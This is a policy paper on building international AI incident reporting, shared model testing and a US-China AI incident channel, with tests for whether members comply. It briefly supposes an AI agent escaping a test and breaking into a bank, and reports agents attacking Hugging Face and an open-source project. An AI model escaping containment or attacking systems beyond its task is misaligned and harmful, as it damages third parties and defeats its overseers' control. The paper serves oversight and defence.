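Canada's prime minister has suggested a body for AI like the Financial Stability Board (FSB). But the FSB relies on its members' bank supervisors to put its work into practice, and most countries have no equivalent supervisors for AI developers. The United States also opposes creating new bodies.

The FSB's method, in which national authorities collect reports using a common format called FIRE, can be used well beyond the FSB itself. The FSB says FIRE is flexible enough for non-financial companies to use, although they are not its main audience. Banks and their suppliers may also agree that the suppliers will report incidents in FIRE. Writing this into banks' contracts with AI developers and cloud companies would bring some of the most important firms into the system without a new law.

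Outside finance, the OECD is the best body to maintain the joint incident form. It has permanent staff, an AI incident framework and experience with developers' reports under the Hiroshima code. China and India are not OECD members, although Indian experts contributed to the framework. The OECD should not handle live reports, because its incident monitor is public and it does not run a response team.

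National CSIRTs should host the live exchange, beginning with those of the G7. Their agencies already meet in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, and the chair's statement of October 2026 supports sharing information on incidents that frontier models cause. The United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027 and could oppose a new body, but an agreement between existing teams would not require one. India could join through the secure channels that the Quad accepted in 2023. China's team could receive CLEAR advice and selected GREEN warnings through FIRST or APCERT, but neither side would share its unpatched flaws.

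The G20 can bring in a wider group of countries. Britain holds its presidency in 2027, the same year the Financial Stability Board (FSB) holds a workshop on FIRE, its common format for reporting incidents. Britain could use the occasion to ask the FSB to add fields for AI. Banks in China, India and the United States could then use the same format even if their countries' response teams never exchanged a confidential report.

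## How to get members to agree, and how to check that they deliver

A test plan or reporting form has no effect until governments accept it, and the governments in these forums want different things from AI. An official can predict much of a negotiation from what each government has published domestically.

### What the main members want

The United States wants other countries to buy American AI and wants no international body to regulate it. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House promised to export American systems to allies and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It also wanted CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks and planned a centre where companies and agencies would share warnings about AI threats. American delegates can therefore support testing and sharing warnings without departing from US policy, as long as nobody presents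 either as regulation.

China mainly wants not to be shut out. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it objected to exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" and favoured an international institution under the UN. Its action plan of July 2025 added support for sharing information on AI threats. Xi Jinping used the title of his article in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) to call for "just, equitable" governance of AI. Chinese officials will probably ask to help design any test and resist one that ends in a public verdict on Chinese models.

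India's priority is to build and use AI at home. Its November 2025 AI governance guidelines list "innovation over restraint" as a principle and rely mostly on existing law. They also recommend a national database of AI incidents, so India would have a practical reason to join an exchange that helped fill it.

The European Union already has binding law and wants its partners' work to fit that law. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, secure them and report serious incidents. The EU would gain most from a common format that developers could also use to meet those duties. Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 imposes no fines, and the government relies on advice and voluntary cooperation. Britain has no general AI law and has focused on security testing. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wrote about AI and the 2027 G20 agenda for the Miami volume.

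Countries without frontier developers mostly ask for computing power, training and a say in decisions. Brazil's 2024 national AI plan proposed investing about 23 billion reais over four years. South Africa used its G20 presidency to promote an "AI for Africa" initiative. Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy has five priority fields, which include health and food security but not cyber defence. These governments would probably accept a security arrangement that came with skills and software fixes. They have less reason to assign scarce staff to one that only sent them warnings.

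### Rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China each fear that anything they share will help the other more. Before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Michael Kratsios alleged in a White House memo that Chinese groups were stealing the most advanced American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A government that believes this will hesitate to explain how its companies protect their models' weights.

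Specialists disagreed about what the Beijing summit had changed. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in the underlying competition. Fudan University (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising. The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels "uncertain".

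The autumn talks went further than sceptics might have expected. At preparatory talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of significant AI incidents and be more transparent, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the countries had just held their first AI dialogue, though it was only the first under Trump, since Joe Biden's officials had met their Chinese counterparts on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

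At the end of Xi's state visit in September, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. They did so in separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The wording is almost the same, except that the White House wrote "SI" and China's State Council wrote "AI", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Yet the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "SI", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Since the two governments' accounts differ even on the name, an official should compare both texts before relying on any sentence in either.

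Neither announcement included the greater transparency that Washington had proposed. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's account of the talks, Xi suggested that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is".

In November, Bessent raised expectations again with a speech in which he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest form of shared evaluation. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they set out contrasting approaches, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects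 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

The main AI outcome in Shenzhen concerned military use. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the agreement Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which was that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new agreement would work. It is also unclear whether a large cyber attack would count as major military action.

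Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. An official should expect this mixture of meetings and restrictions to continue, and design an arrangement that can work despite it.

The incident channel could survive it, because an alert does not require either government to trust the other's intentions. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might take the break-in for an attack by the US government. A prompt call would help both sides avoid that mistake. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents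 would justify using the channel.

These details decide whether a channel works. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, they specified the cable route, the backup radio link and the equipment at each end, and operators tested the line every hour. By contrast, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two militaries have since rebuilt contact through regular meetings. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that their working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that in September the countries agreed to sign a memorandum on the same subject. The AI channel needs a similar working group, with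 named officers and a practice call. Both sides could work towards mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

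Whether a shared evaluation of a Chinese model needs permission probably depends on how testers get access to it. A Chinese developer would probably need permission to send unreleased weights to a foreign institute. The institute could instead test the model through a programming interface, or wait for the developer to publish the weights. Partners who want to test a Chinese model before its release should ask for remote access, or have a Chinese institute run an agreed set of tests inside China and share the logs.

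With the draft, both governments now claim the right to stop a dangerous model from leaving the country, and both say this is partly to prevent misuse. They could compare which hacking abilities would lead them to restrict a model, without discussing any particular company.

### Scholarly proposals for rivals

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether joint work between rivals might speed up dangerous capabilities, help one side more than the other, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. It rates two areas as relatively suitable for cooperation, shared protocols and verification, which means ways for one country to check that another is keeping a promise about AI. A protocol for reporting incidents carries little risk by these standards, whereas a joint library of working attacks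 would raise all four concerns.

Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) draws on the history of nuclear safety. A country can help its rival adopt a simple safety device by describing the idea in public. In 1962, for instance, an American official spoke openly about electronic locks on nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt them. Sharing a complex system requires long contact between scientists, which takes trust and can reveal secrets. By analogy, governments could immediately publish advice on isolating AI agents during tests, but help with securing a particular data centre would be much harder to arrange.

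Scientists from both countries have also tried to agree on limits. In March 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyber attacks on its own. OpenAI's own "Critical" rating puts its Astra models at or near that line, and no government has treated that rating as a reason to stop. This suggests rivals will find it easier to agree on what to do after a model reaches a threshold than on a ban.

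The usual objection is that a rival can attend the meetings, learn what it can and hide its own incidents. Partners can limit that loss by exchanging information of equal value in small steps and stopping if nothing comes back. A deeper objection follows from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which predicts that major powers will deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, including by cyber attack. If so, helping a rival to secure its data centres would weaken deterrence. But the paper also calls on states to keep powerful models away from terrorists, and a warning about a criminal group that has stolen model weights would serve that aim without protecting anyone's data centre from sabotage.

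### Flaws that governments want to keep

Intelligence agencies use unpatched flaws to enter foreign networks. If they report a flaw to the software's maker, they lose that way in, so they have reason to keep their best finds out of any exchange. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. An anonymous group published the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England.

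The case for keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how soon someone else will find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) used a private collection of about 200 exploits to estimate that outsiders discovered 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public bug records and put the figure at 15 to 20%. Both estimates predate models that can search every major operating system for flaws. Several developers can now run the same search, and anyone with an open model may be able to repeat it some months later. Rediscovery is therefore probably much more likely than in 2017, which weakens the argument for secrecy.

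Officials should not ask intelligence agencies to hand over their collections of undisclosed software flaws, because the agencies will refuse. The agreement can be limited to flaws that a model finds during a shared evaluation and flaws that attackers are already using. It should require members to report every such flaw to the software's maker. Without this clause, a partner's report could end up in the American collection, because the American charter for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, which the White House published in 2017, allows exceptions for flaws that come with restrictions from foreign partners.

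### Secrecy rules

Secrecy rules can stop a government from sharing information even when it wants to. An intelligence service normally needs approval from whoever supplied a secret before passing it on, so a warning based on secrets from three countries needs three approvals before it can go to a fourth. The engineers who would act on the warning often have no security clearance. Similarly, the American thresholds for dangerous models are classified, so testers cannot tell their partners which results would alarm officials in Washington.

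Agencies have good reason to be cautious, since a detailed warning can reveal to intruders how they were detected. But defenders usually need to know what to look for, not how the agency found it. In May 2023 the Five Eyes published a joint advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had entered American critical infrastructure. The advisory listed the commands the group used, so that companies could search their logs for them. Intelligence reports often have a "tear line", and the text below it is safe to share more widely. Partners could require a tear line in every incident report, so that the part for engineers is ready on the first day.

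### Companies that own the models

A government cannot promise its partners access to a model that belongs to a company. For example, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's institute at a time when the White House wanted to test new models first. Britain could only request access, because the company had no legal duty to supply the model.

The EU has the strongest legal power to make developers cooperate. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation and to fine a developer that refuses. The Commission must protect trade secrets, though, so it could not simply pass a developer's files to India or Brazil. Other governments can refuse to buy frontier models from developers that do not submit to the shared evaluation. Developers may accept the shared evaluation more readily if the partners agree that it will replace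 several national ones.

Access to models for defence is a separate problem, because American organisations got restricted models such as Mythos first. Bessent argued in November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. His argument reassures only countries that can use the American models.

Developers can fairly reply that every additional user makes theft or misuse more likely. But most organisations need the fixes more than they need access to the model. A software maker in Indonesia could send its code to a trusted operator, who would run the restricted model on it and return a list of flaws with proposed patches. The partners could start with programs that many hospitals and utilities use. The operator would have to delete its copy of the findings, or software makers would suspect that an intelligence agency was reading them.

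### Regulation and the needs of poorer members

American officials tend to see any duty to test a model as a step towards licensing it. That was one reason the United States resisted new bodies in Chapel Hill, and in Shenzhen Trump again opposed global rules that could stifle AI. The best reply is that his administration itself proposed the incident notifications to China. It objects to international control over what companies may release, but it is willing to exchange warnings. Drafters should describe the work as measurement and notification, and add that no test result obliges a member to restrict a model. The EU could still apply its own law to the same result.

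For poorer members, the main problem is often a lack of basic security rather than frontier AI. In June 2024 ransomware hit a national data centre in Indonesia and disrupted more than 200 government bodies. Officials then admitted that most of the data there had no backup. Backups and trained staff would have helped far more than an early warning about AI models.

Richer members worry that training will take over the agenda, because a forum can pay for courses indefinitely without its members exchanging any reports. A forum can avoid this by making training part of the work. Analysts from Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia could run some of the tests in a shared evaluation or spend six months in a partner's response team. Kenya's institute has already helped to analyse the hacking results in the network's third exercise. Members that pay for such places also get contacts they can call in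 an emergency.

### Choosing the form of the agreement

A narrow agreement is easier to sign than a broad one. The 2015 promise between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping covered only commercial theft, and there would have been no promise if they had included ordinary spying. A broad agreement lets members trade, for example by offering training in return for incident reports. The best combination is a short list of duties and a longer list of benefits, which gives countries a reason to join and little to dispute.

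Binding rules are too slow for this subject, but purely voluntary ones are easy to ignore. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has a workable middle course. Its recommendations are not a treaty, but teams from other members inspect each country, publish ratings and can have it placed on a "grey list". *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found that listed countries lost capital inflows worth an average of 7.6% of GDP. Investors would not react like this to a bad rating for AI incident sharing, but peer inspection and published ratings would still give ministers a reason to fix a weak system before the inspectors arrived.

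A small group can start sooner, keep secrets better and settle its methods before others join, but its warnings don't reach countries outside it. The founders should publish conditions for entry, such as a 24-hour contact, a law that protects confidential reports, and a successful trial exchange of information. A country like Brazil would then know how to join, and nobody would have to reopen the political question of who belongs.

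Using an existing body is usually better than creating one, because it already has staff and the United States objects to new bodies. But an existing body may treat the work as its lowest priority. Governments can reduce that risk by making one official responsible for the work and reviewing the arrangement after two years. If the review finds, for instance, that nobody combined the warnings from banks and power companies, the case for a new body will be much stronger.

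### How the G20 Research Group scores promises

The G20 Research Group is the best-known independent judge of whether G20 members keep their commitments. Its researchers pick a sample of priority commitments from each summit, usually a small share of the total, and look for public evidence of what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 if it did nothing or acted against the commitment.

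The group averages these scores and often converts the average into a percentage:

percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

Suppose that out of 20 members, 12 score +1, five score 0 and three score −1. The average is 9/20, or +0.45, which converts to 72.5%. That is close to the group's long-run average of about 71% across all subjects. The 71% does not mean that members kept 71% of their promises, though readers often take it that way. A score of 50% could mean that every member did half of what it had promised, or that half of the members complied fully and the other half did nothing. For an incident channel between two countries, the second case would mean that one country sent reports and the other never did.

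The scores are a weaker guide to AI and cyber security than to most subjects. Both make up a small part of the sample, so the average for either is based on a few promises from different years. John Kirton, who co-edited the Miami volume, counted only one AI commitment among those made at Asheville. The researchers also depend on public evidence, but response teams exchange their most useful reports in confidence, so a government could score +1 for publishing a strategy and get no credit for a phone call that stopped an attack.

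Vague promises also score well. If leaders adopt the Carolina Principles in Miami, almost any national AI programme will count as progress towards them. A precise promise to report within 24 hours is worth much more, but it is easier to break and so may score lower.

### What happened to the 2015 promise on cyber theft

The promise that Obama and Xi made, and that G20 leaders repeated in Antalya, is the best test of a cyber commitment between rivals. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, examined intrusions by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China. It reported a steep fall in the number of networks they had broken into, so at first sight China had complied.

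But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye also pointed to reforms in the Chinese military and pressure from the US government. The remaining groups may also have become better at hiding. By November 2018 a senior NSA official had said publicly that China had broken the agreement, and the next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over a long campaign against technology companies.

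The number of attacks is a poor measure of whether an agreement works, because it can change for other reasons and nobody sees every attack. Officials will learn more by checking what the agreement controls directly, such as whether members answer the phone when another member calls.

### Tests for a new arrangement

Members should agree on the tests before the arrangement starts, for the same reason that testers write their plan before they see a model. The targets below are starting points for negotiation.

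| Question | How to check | Target for the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Does somebody answer? | Unannounced calls, including at night and on holidays | Officials answer nine in ten within an hour |
| Do reports arrive in time? | Hours from discovery to receipt, for the slowest report as well as the median | Every urgent report within 24 hours |
| Do members report real events? | Serious incidents that later became public, and the share that partners already knew about | At least half |
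| Do recipients act? | Reports after which somebody fixed a flaw, blocked an attack or searched for the same traces | At least half |
| Can partners reproduce results? | A second institute repeats a sample of runs on an open model | No gap larger than chance would explain |
| Do all members benefit? | Fixes and training places that went to countries without frontier developers | Every such member receives some of each |
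| Does the work outlast the host? | A repeat of the calls three months after a new presidency begins | No fall in the answer rate |

The number of reports alone can mislead, because a year with none may mean that there were no incidents or that members didn't report them. Comparing the reports with public incidents helps to tell which. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and agents in a British government test attacked an open-source project. If partners had learned of both from the news, the channel would have scored zero out of two, even if it had carried many minor reports.

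Averages can also hide the most important failure. If five reports arrive after 3, 5, 6, 9 and 200 hours, the median is six hours, even though the last report took more than eight days and may have been the one about a power grid.

Members will be tempted to inflate their figures by sending trivial reports, so the share of reports that led to action should count for more than the total number. A permanent body such as the OECD could publish the totals each year and keep the contents of the reports confidential. Auditors with security clearance could check the totals against a sample of the logs.

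The US–China channel is a good place to try the simplest of these tests. Either government could place a practice call before the leaders meet in Miami, record how long the other took to answer, and tell the public only whether the call went through.
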